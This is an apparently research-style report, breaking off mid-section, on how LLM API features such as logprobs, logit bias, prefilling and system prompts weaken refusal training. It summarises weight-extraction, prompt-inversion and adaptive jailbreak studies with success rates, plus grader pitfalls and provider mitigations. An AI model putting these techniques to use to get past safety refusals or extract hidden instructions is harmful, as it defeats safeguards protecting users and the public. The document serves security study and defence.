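# API features as side channels that weaken language model safety training

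## What a model API exposes and what safety training changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, and other companies reach them through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a request, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer. Depending on the provider and the model, a customer can also ask for the probabilities the model used to choose each word, set standing instructions, write the first words of the reply, change how randomly the model picks its words, or train a private copy on new examples. Customers want these features for ordinary reasons, such as getting an answer in a format that other software can read. Researchers have shown that the same features can weaken safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

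### From scores to words

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the vocabulary of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, at 32,000 tokens and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100,000. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

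p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n))

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the API returns only text, the caller sees one token, most often A, and learns almost nothing about the probabilities without asking many times. If the API also returns the log-probability (logprob) of the most likely token, which is the natural logarithm of its probability, the caller sees −0.408 for A and can convert it back to 0.665. The caller then knows that B and C share the other 0.335,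 but not how it is split. With all three logprobs (−0.408, −1.408 and −2.408), the caller has the whole distribution and the exact differences between the logits. The caller still can't determine the logits themselves, because logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model that returned every logit, but OpenAI's API can return some of the likely tokens at each position. *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a limit of five, and the current reference page, *Create chat completion*, gives a limit of 20 on models that support the feature.

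Two other settings change the logits before softmax. Logit bias lets the caller add a number of their choice to the logits of specific tokens. Adding 2 to C in the example makes the logits 2, 1 and 2, and C's probability rises from 0.090 to 0.422. Temperature divides all the logits by one number, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it out.

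### A conversation is one long text

Even in a chat product, the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running models, describes the conversion in its guide *Chat templates*. Each message has a role: "system" for instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages, or "assistant" for the model's own. A chat template joins the messages into one sequence and adds control tokens to mark where each turn starts or ends. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead.

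So the roles are a convention that the model learned in training. Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model wrote the text after the assistant marker. If the interface permits it, a caller can write the start of the assistant's reply and have the model continue it. This is called prefilling, and Hugging Face recommends it for harmless purposes such as starting a reply in JSON, a data format, so that the rest is also JSON.

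### What safety training does to the odds

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge and varied corpus, and then adjust it with further rounds of training. According to Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, the safety part typically fine-tunes the model on human preferences and on feedback from other AI systems, so that it refuses certain categories of request. In terms of the example, let A open a helpful answer to a harmful request, B open a refusal, and C open anything else. Before safety training, the answer leads with 0.665. If training lifts B's logit from 1 to 6, the refusal rises to about 0.98 and the answer drops to just under 0.02. (Real training shifts every logit at once, by changing the weights, the stored numbers from which the model computes them.)

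Safety training makes an answer to a harmful request unlikely, but the answer is still in the model's output distribution. If the API returns logprobs, a caller who gets a refusal can also tell how close the model came to answering.

Wei and colleagues give two reasons why safety training fails. Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. Pretraining also covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model has abilities it was never taught to refuse to use, a problem they call mismatched generalization. Their tests covered only some of what an API allows, because they assumed an attacker in a chat window who could not alter the system prompt or the message history. Their attacks still succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they evaluated, against GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Those models are old,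 so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the argument about coverage is less dated. If developers mostly train and test refusals on ordinary conversations, the model has rarely encountered a reply that someone else has started or token probabilities that someone else has changed. This gap matters more because later work found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

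### Side channels in the strict and the loose sense

The term side channel comes from cryptography. An attacker who cannot break a cipher can instead measure how long a chip takes to do a calculation, or how much power it draws, and infer the secret key. Language models have side channels in this strict sense. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, inferred the topics of encrypted chats with 28 models from only the size and timing of the data packets. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a post on the same attack, relates it to those hardware attacks and to 2024 work that recovered the lengths of individual tokens from packet sizes. OpenAI now pads its streamed replies with random characters by default to even out their sizes.

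This report uses "side channel" more loosely, to mean any interface feature that gives a caller information or control beyond an ordinary text answer to an ordinary message. The provider has usually documented the feature and offers it on purpose. The person exploiting it is the customer, whereas *Whisper Leak* concerns an eavesdropper. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model through its documented outputs, while explicitly assuming that the attacker learns nothing from timing. A cryptographer might call that a side channel, but most would not use the term for a system prompt, which leaks nothing and only lets the caller steer the model.

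The difference between leaking and steering matters for defence because a provider can make the numbers it returns less precise, but this doesn't work for instructions it has agreed to follow. Several features both leak information and let users steer the model.

| Feature | What the caller gets | Leaks information | Grants control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs | The odds of the chosen token and of its likeliest rivals | Yes | No |
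| Logit bias | Higher or lower scores for chosen tokens | Indirectly, through its effect on the output | Yes |
| Prefilling | The first words of the reply | Little | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the conversation | Little | Yes |
| Sampling settings, several replies per request | More or less random output, and more draws of it | Some, through repetition | Yes |
| Forced output formats | A fixed structure for the reply | Little | Yes |
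| Fine-tuning endpoint | A private copy trained on the caller's data | Yes, through reported training losses | Yes |
| Reasoning text and refusal labels | Some of the model's working, or the category of a refusal | Yes | No |

Providers are withdrawing some of these features. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and logprobs from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, always reason. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prefilling as an error and tells developers to omit the sampling settings. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

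### Who can do what, and which safeguards apply

An ordinary user types into a finished product and reads the replies, but someone else wrote the system prompt and chose the settings. Wei and colleagues tested roughly this level of access.

The API customer's software assembles each request. In OpenAI's chat interface, it supplies the instructions, the user's messages and the record of what the assistant said earlier. The customer can also use any feature in the table above that the provider offers, within limits the provider sets.

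Anyone who holds a model's weights, usually by downloading an open-weight model, can read every logit, write the opening of any reply, and retrain the model without going through a provider. Closing an API feature therefore does not restrict them.

The safeguards divide similarly into refusal training, which is in the weights and so comes with every copy of the model, and systems that the provider runs around the model. Anthropic screens requests to Claude Fable 5.2 with safety classifiers, which are separate models that can decline a request. Customers can have many of the declined requests retried on an older Claude model. Anthropic reserves Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, for organisations it has verified. OpenAI asks API customers to attach a stable identifier for each end user, which helps it find the person behind a violation. It also offers a moderation check that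 customers can set to either score or block inputs and outputs. For GPT-6 Astra, it runs background monitoring for signs of misalignment, which concerns the model's conduct more than the caller's. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly where attack and defence look alike at first.

Downloaded weights include none of this machinery. An experiment on an open-weight model therefore tests only the training in the weights, while an experiment through a commercial API tests the weights together with whatever filters the provider was running at the time. A high attack success rate on an open-weight model does not carry over to a product with classifiers in front of it. Nor does a low rate through an API show that the model's safety training is robust, since the filters may be blocking attacks that the model itself would not refuse.

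### Attack success rate

Most of the evidence on these features is reported as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfills under a given method, as judged by a stated grader. The word "attack" is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts harmful requests rather than attempts, and studies differ in how many attempts they allow per request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01, the same method succeeds 1% of the time with one attempt and about 60% of the time with 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison reported 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and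 the second had one.

The choice of grader causes the larger confusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored them with three graders. Attacks that translate the request into a little-used language had a success rate of 96.0% when the grader only checked for stock refusal phrases, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model that judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read one model's final responses and found that 31 out of 50 only translated the request back into English, which avoids any refusal phrase but gives no help. Readers can't correct for the grader by applying a fixed discount, because neither the classifier nor the language model is consistently stricter. A different attack, which wraps the request in fiction, scored zero under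 the classifier and 37.3% under the language model.

Comparing graders with human labels gives some idea of which to trust. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common graders on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but people had marked about a third of the answers it counted as successes as failures. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, success rates fell when three graders had to agree, most of all for methods whose original graders were permissive.

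Comparing systems' failure rates requires using the same grader throughout, but the grader's errors can still distort the comparison. The expected measured failure rate equals the grader's hit rate times the true failure rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the true non-failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both truly fail half the time and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader catches 76% of real failures in the first system, with 16% false alarms, and 90% in the second, with 30% false alarms. The measured failure rates are therefore 46% and 60%, a 14-point gap between equally safe systems.

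Some API features make a model's output strange, and crude graders tend to misjudge strange output. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2, an older model from Meta, answer each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The phrase-matching grader marked every request as a success, while the language-model grader marked half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or irrelevant to the question.

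## What token probabilities reveal about the model itself

Log-probabilities collected over many replies can reveal facts that a model's provider keeps secret. In 2024, two research groups used them to measure the size of commercial models, and one group recovered a whole layer of weights. There is little evidence that this information makes refusals easier to defeat.

### Why a model's outputs fit in a small space

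Before it scores any tokens, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits, z:

z = W h

The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of logits. In the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested, the vector has 8,192 numbers and the list has 32,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. W is the same for every prompt, so all the variation in the logits comes from those 8,192 numbers.

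Take a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that the logits are (a, b, a + b, a − b). The hidden vector (1, 0) gives the output (1, 0, 1, 1), and the hidden vector (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other output is a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. The hidden vector (2, 3), for instance, gives

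2 × (1, 0, 1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, −1).

No prompt can make this model produce (2, 3, 4, −1), because the third logit always equals the sum of the first two.

An outsider who sees only outputs can tell that the hidden vector has two numbers, because once they have two independent outputs, every later one is a combination of those two. They can also complete a partial output. If it begins with 2 and 3, the rest has to be 5 and −1. They can even learn W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The two outputs, written side by side as columns, happen to equal W, but the outsider can't know that. Doubling every entry of W and halving the hidden vectors would give the same outputs, as would infinitely many other pairs of matrix and hidden vectors.

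APIs return log-probabilities and not logits, so each output has an unknown constant subtracted from every entry, but this doesn't protect the model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the restriction also applies to probabilities. An outsider can cancel the constant by subtracting the average of an output's entries from each entry. Centred this way, (2, 3, 5, −1) becomes (−0.25, 0.75, 2.75, −3.25), which is still twice the centred first output plus three times the centred second.

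Rounding makes the count less clear-cut in real models, because tiny errors spread the outputs slightly outside their small space. Researchers therefore look for a sharp drop in variation between the directions in which outputs really vary and those that contain only rounding error. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models of known size, where they could read every logit directly, and the count was within one of the correct number for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 768 hidden dimensions. They counted 757, and inspection showed that the model was effectively using only that many.

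### The 2024 extractions

Carlini and colleagues then studied five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI gave permission in advance, which the researchers could not get for any other production models. An API that returned logprobs and accepted a logit bias revealed enough to reconstruct the complete logits.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Last layer |
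|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered for $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered for $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted; estimated at $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted; estimated at $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted; estimated at $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. The researchers recovered the matrices from ada and babbage for under $20 in total, and these matched the true weights almost exactly after accounting for the unknown change of coordinates. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure, and they deleted all the data from the attack.

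In the LLaMA model above, which has 65 billion parameters, the layer W contains only about 262 million of them, or 0.4%. The result was still striking because nobody had previously extracted any exact weights from a deployed model of this kind.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same leak at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the sharp drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit because faulty outputs can only push the count up. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two, and estimated about 7 billion active parameters because that is typical for models of this width. The total could be much higher if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

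Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability, issuing confidential warnings and withholding a number. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to see it as a feature, partly because customers could use it to check what a provider is serving them, and they concluded that companies didn't need to change how they run their APIs. They argued that knowing the hidden size doesn't let a competitor fully recover the last layer or build a better model. The leak makes some known attacks easier, but they didn't expect much harm from that.

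### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020, but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies that December. After the customary 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both adopted one of the defences the researchers had proposed, limiting requests that combine logprobs with a logit bias. This made extraction considerably more expensive, though still possible in principle. Anthropic didn't need to change its API because it had never offered a logit bias.

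Access to logprobs has narrowed further since then. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still allowed access to them, and only for a handful of models. OpenAI has restricted them further with GPT-6. The 2024 attack is therefore mostly unusable against the strongest commercial models, although the mathematics applies to any model with a last layer of this type.

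### How far down the leak goes

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. The attack depends on the last step being a matrix multiplication, but the layers before it also include nonlinear operations, which no single matrix can reproduce.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) suggests that a better technique would not be enough to overcome the obstacle. Khilar built a toy model with a hidden vector of 64 numbers and tested which of the weights just below the last layer affect the output. In one matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters could vary without changing any output, because they act only on directions that the model's inputs never use. An outsider can't recover such weights, however many outputs they collect. Khilar is an independent researcher who tested only a very small model, and there is still no proof for realistic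 architectures, but the result explains why access to outputs might never be enough.

Even the last layer is hard to recover completely. Most models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the final multiplication, which places it on a sphere. W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape determines W up to an unknown rotation. The 2025 paper by Finlayson and colleagues estimated that gathering enough outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipsoid for the 70-billion-parameter model would then take thousands of years of computing with their software, though they advise treating this extrapolation with caution. The rotation would still be unknown, because rotating W and the hidden vectors together leaves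 every output unchanged.

The ellipsoid also acts as a signature that identifies which model produced an output. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports that the order in which a model ranks its tokens is a signature too, and shows that forging this second signature is computationally hard. An outsider can therefore often recognise a model from its outputs without being able to reconstruct it.

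### Numerical precision

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The FP32 format uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Formats with fewer bits save memory and time but leave larger gaps between the values they can represent. AI companies rarely say which formats they use.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed that 20 logprobs from a single API call are enough to tell these formats apart (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, ICLR 2026). The method works because every logprob at a given position equals its logit minus the same constant. In the three-token example from the previous section, the logprobs were −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Adding 2.408 to each gives 2, 1 and 0. A single constant would be unlikely to turn all three into whole numbers if the computer had stored the logits much more finely than that.

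The same reasoning applies to real formats, even though their values are unevenly spaced. If adding one constant to all 20 logprobs gives values that a coarse format can represent, the logits were almost certainly in that format. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, while the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. Google's Gemini 2.0 used FP32.

FP32 logits do not show that the whole model runs at that precision, because its other layers can use a different format. The precision of the logits is a minor trade secret, but it took only one API call to obtain, and the 2024 restrictions on combining logprobs with a logit bias would not have prevented this.

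### Whether the leak weakens refusals

Carlini and colleagues wrote that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences" of learning a model's last layer. They thought knowing the layer might improve other attacks on the same model, but left that for later research. They also left open whether this kind of extraction is more dangerous than the older practice of training an imitation model on the original model's answers.

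Knowing the last layer's weights, W, probably does little by itself to weaken refusals. The earlier layers have mostly determined whether the model will answer or refuse, and W only converts their output into token scores. Knowing the width of the hidden vector or the format of the logits is even less useful, since neither indicates which requests the model will refuse.

The leak could weaken refusals only if the recovered information revealed something about refusal that an attacker could not already see in the reply and its logprobs. The attacker would then have to use it to choose a different request or setting, because knowing a provider's weights does not let anyone change them. A convincing experiment would run the same attack with and without the recovered information and compare success rates under the same grader. Otherwise, a success might be due to the logprobs themselves, which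 can help an attacker who knows nothing about W. Neither 2024 paper includes such an experiment, and no later study appears to include one.

In the closest work, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from the token probabilities in the reply. The probabilities at each step lie in a low-dimensional space, so the researchers could compress them to a few thousand numbers without losing information and give the second model many steps of the reply instead of one. For Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of held-out prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method they tested.

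This could matter for safety if the hidden text were a system prompt with rules about what to refuse, since an attacker who knows the rules can look for gaps in them. But system prompts proved much harder to recover. On a 100-point measure of word overlap between the recovered and true texts, the method scored 89 for ordinary prompts and only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised those scores to 51 and 44. Nazir and colleagues think the gap arises because developers train chat models not to reveal their system prompts. They also suspect that more robust safety training explains why the method recovered only 33% of ordinary prompts from Llama 3. They did not test whether a recovered prompt helps anyone get past a refusal.

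*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the low-rank argument from single tokens to whole passages. The researchers built large tables with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations, and filled them with scores from several small open-weight models. These tables were also close to low-rank. This doesn't follow from the shape of the last layer, and the pattern was absent before training. The low-rank structure let the researchers approximate a model's continuation of one prompt by combining its outputs for other prompts, even ones made of scrambled words.

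Golowich and colleagues suggest that this might get a harmful request past a filter that screens prompts, but they list it as an open question. Their much more limited experiment used 50 ordinary Wikipedia passages, 15-token continuations and a model with about a billion parameters, and they still had to give the model the original passage to work out the right combination. More fundamentally, the procedure imitates what the model itself would have written, so if safety training has taught the model to refuse a request, a faithful imitation will also be a refusal. The method could therefore at most bypass the filters around a model, without undoing the training in its weights.

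Golowich, Liu and Shetty went on to prove, in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with approximately this structure if it can query the logits. In principle, an outsider with enough access to logits could therefore build a close imitation of the whole model and test attacks on it in private. "Efficient" here means only that the resources required grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so the algorithm could still need far more than is practical. The theorem also assumes a kind of access to logits that most commercial providers no longer give.

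## How token probabilities help a caller get past refusals

Logprobs let a caller see how close a model came to answering a request it refused. In 2024, researchers used them to find wording that got past the refusals of several leading models. The probabilities also reveal some information about text hidden from the caller, such as a system prompt.

### Why a score helps more than a refusal

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting to answer a harmful request, and rewording the request raises the chance to 1 in 1,000. A caller who sends each version once will almost certainly get two refusals, and can't tell from them that the rewording made an answer ten times as likely. Even after 1,000 attempts with each version, the chance of seeing at least one answer is only about 10% for the first and 63% for the second. If the API returns the relevant logprob, the caller can see the difference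 after sending each version once, because the logprob is −9.21 for the first and −6.91 for the second.

The caller can then build on small improvements. A four-digit lock can take 10,000 attempts to open, but it takes at most 40 if it clicks whenever a digit is right. Unlike correct digits, changes to a prompt that help separately may not help together. A logprob also covers only the next token, and a model can begin as if to comply and then decline.

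Researchers use the term "gray-box" for attacks that rely on partial information about a model, such as token probabilities. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) places them between black-box attacks, which use only text, and white-box attacks, which use the model's weights.

### The adaptive attacks of 2024

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, on 50 harmful requests. They wrote a template that could hold any request and adapted it to some of the models. Where logprobs were available, an automated search then used them as feedback to refine the wording. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 graded the answer 10 out of 10.

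| Model | Template alone | With logprob feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma (7B) | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2 (7B) | 90% | 100% |

The attack needed feedback from token probabilities to succeed on the Llama models, but feedback made no difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, most of the gain came from rewriting the template by hand, which raised the success rate from zero to 72% before the search began. Changing the template also worked on R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist automated attacks. R2D2 withstood the standard template in 92% of cases but failed against a differently structured one.

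The study reported 100% success rates across nearly all leading models, but Claude never returned logprobs, so the Claude results came from other features. Prefilling succeeded on every request for all six Claude models tested, although the GPT-4 grader wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's answers as successes. The researchers also tried wording on Claude that they had refined with GPT-4's logprobs. This worked on 96% to 100% of requests for four of the models and on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Withholding logprobs therefore did not fully protect Claude from attacks developed on another company's model. An attacker today could try the same with an open-weight model.

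Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed repeated attempts (up to 100 restarts for Claude 2.1), so these rates describe what a persistent attacker can achieve. They also acknowledge that an answer with a perfect score isn't always useful to an attacker.

OpenAI had already changed its API so that a logit bias no longer affected the reported logprobs. This disabled two earlier attacks, but the study's attack didn't need a logit bias. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same request 1,000 times, with settings meant to make its output repeatable, the logprobs varied. This accidental noise made the search less effective, though it still mostly succeeded.

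### Traces of hidden text

Every earlier token can affect the probabilities of the next one. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced single words in Wikipedia passages with synonyms and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Small differences remained even when the replaced word was far back in the text. Much of the information about the earlier text was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which a caller who sees only text would almost never encounter.

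They then trained a second model, an inverter, to work backwards from the probabilities to the prompt. It learned from 2.33 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities that Llama 2 gave for the first token of its reply. On unseen prompts of the same kind, it recovered 27% word for word from the base model and 23% from the chat version. A similar inverter that was given only the chat model's text recovered none exactly. On unfamiliar kinds of prompt, exact recovery from the chat model fell to 8% for coding requests and 7% for a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm.

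Nazir and colleagues improved on these results by using the probabilities from several tokens of the reply. They recovered 60% of coding requests to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. Their method also compresses the probabilities, so they estimated that inverting GPT-3.5 Turbo from a single position would take about 4,600 logprobs instead of about 100,000.

Even 4,600 probabilities are far more than the 20 that OpenAI's API returns. When Morris and colleagues hid parts of the distribution from their inverter, recovery stayed poor until they had restored almost all of it. An attacker therefore has to reconstruct most of the missing probabilities, and both groups showed that this can in principle be done by exploiting a logit bias. Nazir and colleagues note that removing the logit bias would block their attack. A cap of 20 protects refusals much less, because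 a search for better wording needs to track the probabilities of only one or a few tokens.

Inversion from text has improved too. The best-known method, output2prompt, recovered 21% of prompts exactly on the test where Nazir and colleagues reached 51%. It uses about 64 replies per hidden prompt. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) uses only one reply and trains its inverter on text generated by the target model. But this method may return a different prompt that would produce a similar reply, which is less useful to someone who wants the exact wording of hidden instructions.

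It isn't clear that logprobs are better than text for recovering system prompts. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried earlier methods on 500 synthetic system prompts given to Llama 2 Chat. Neither the logprob method of Morris and colleagues (2023) nor the text-based output2prompt recovered any of them exactly. On a 100-point measure of word overlap, the logprob method scored 42 and output2prompt scored 50. The comparison favored output2prompt, which can combine several replies, while the logprob method was designed for the probabilities at a single position. Using logprobs, Nazir and colleagues did better than output2prompt on real system prompts for the same model, but recovered them only in part. Logprobs can leak the gist of a concealed system prompt and some of its wording, but there is little evidence that they reveal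 long instructions verbatim.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs prompts exactly, token by token, from a model's hidden vectors, which an ordinary commercial API does not return.

### Which providers still return logprobs

At the end of 2026, OpenAI withholds logprobs whenever a model reasons before answering, so callers can't get them from its strongest models. OpenAI lets developers turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and its guide has no instruction to remove logprobs from those requests. According to a developer's post in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, some older models without reasoning, including GPT-4.1 nano, have returned the maximum of 20 logprobs per token. Another developer, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traced the policy of withholding logprobs back to o1-preview,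 OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Google has changed its policy on providing logprobs for Gemini more than once. In January 2025, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* listed Gemini among the models that did not provide them. Some developers had been able to get them, but one reported in *Get logprobs at output token level* that Google cut off access for the day after three requests. In July, Dong (2025) announced official support through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. The statement by Finlayson and colleagues in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major provider still offering logprobs was therefore too strong. When J_Kvt later asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get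 them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is unclear whether the same policy covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October 2026.

Anthropic has been the most consistent in withholding token probabilities. Claude returned no logprobs in the 2024 attacks, and *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) still gave Anthropic's API as an example of one that deliberately exposes little beyond text.

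### What removing logprobs achieves

Returning fewer logprobs, rather than none, gives a provider only partial protection. *JULI* (2025) reports an attack on Llama 3 8B that extracts harmful content from the probabilities. On one set of requests, the average harmfulness score was 1.40 without the attack, 3.12 with five logprobs per token, 3.64 with 50, and 4.09 with all of them. Cutting the number from ten to five did not reduce the score.

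Without logprobs, a caller can estimate a probability by sending the same request many times and counting the answers, as *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* describes for a different purpose. Rare outcomes require many requests. Estimating a probability of 1 in 1,000 with a typical error of 10% of its value would take about 100,000 replies. If counting were the only alternative, removing logprobs would be a strong defence. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) accordingly expects attacks based on logprobs to weaken when an API returns only text.

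But attackers who can't see token probabilities can switch to other methods. One text-only attack uses the target model's own written judgements instead. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that separate papers usually allow different budgets of queries and helper models, but Zhang and colleagues tested this attack and the logprob attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues on the same models, with the same 50 harmful requests.

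| Model | Before the search | With logprobs | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Unavailable | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Unavailable | 40% |

The logprobs did not produce a higher success rate on any of the four models that allowed a comparison. The researchers suspect that the logprob attack did worse on GPT-4.1 mini because the attack pushes openly for a compliant reply, which may trigger the model's defences. They found a similar pattern for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is processing for someone else. On three models, the success rates were 61%, 86% and 77% with logprobs, and 75%, 88% and 75% with text alone.

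This is good evidence that an attacker can do without logprobs, but weaker evidence about how much effort logprobs save. Three of the four comparisons tied at 100%, which could hide a large difference in effort. The text-only attack needed between 5 and 79 queries on average, depending on the model, but Zhang and colleagues give no matching averages for the logprob attack. Both attacks also started from wording tailored to particular models in the 2024 study, so the text-only attack may have benefited from earlier work with logprobs. Zhang and colleagues say their method does not depend on that wording, and they also ran it from random starting points.

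A model can refuse to give an attacker text-only feedback. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to make the judgements that the attack on refusals required, so the search had no feedback to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest training other models to refuse in the same way, and monitoring for long runs of similar requests. This kind of training can't stop a leak through logprobs, because the API reports the probabilities even when the model refuses. Removing logprobs therefore forces the attacker to rely on text feedback, which safety training can suppress, though most of the models in this comparison still gave it.

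## Why a supplied opening weakens refusals

Prefilling lets the caller write the start of the model's reply, where refusals normally begin. Research since the 2024 attacks on Claude has explained why this simple feature is so effective and has found the same weakness in dozens of newer open-weight models.

### The part the model no longer writes

Each token's probability depends on the request and on the reply so far. If x is the request and y1, y2, …, yn are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

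P(y1, …, yn | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". With prefilling, the caller fixes the first k tokens. The first token that the model chooses for itself is number k + 1, which it draws from

P(next token | x, y1, …, yk)

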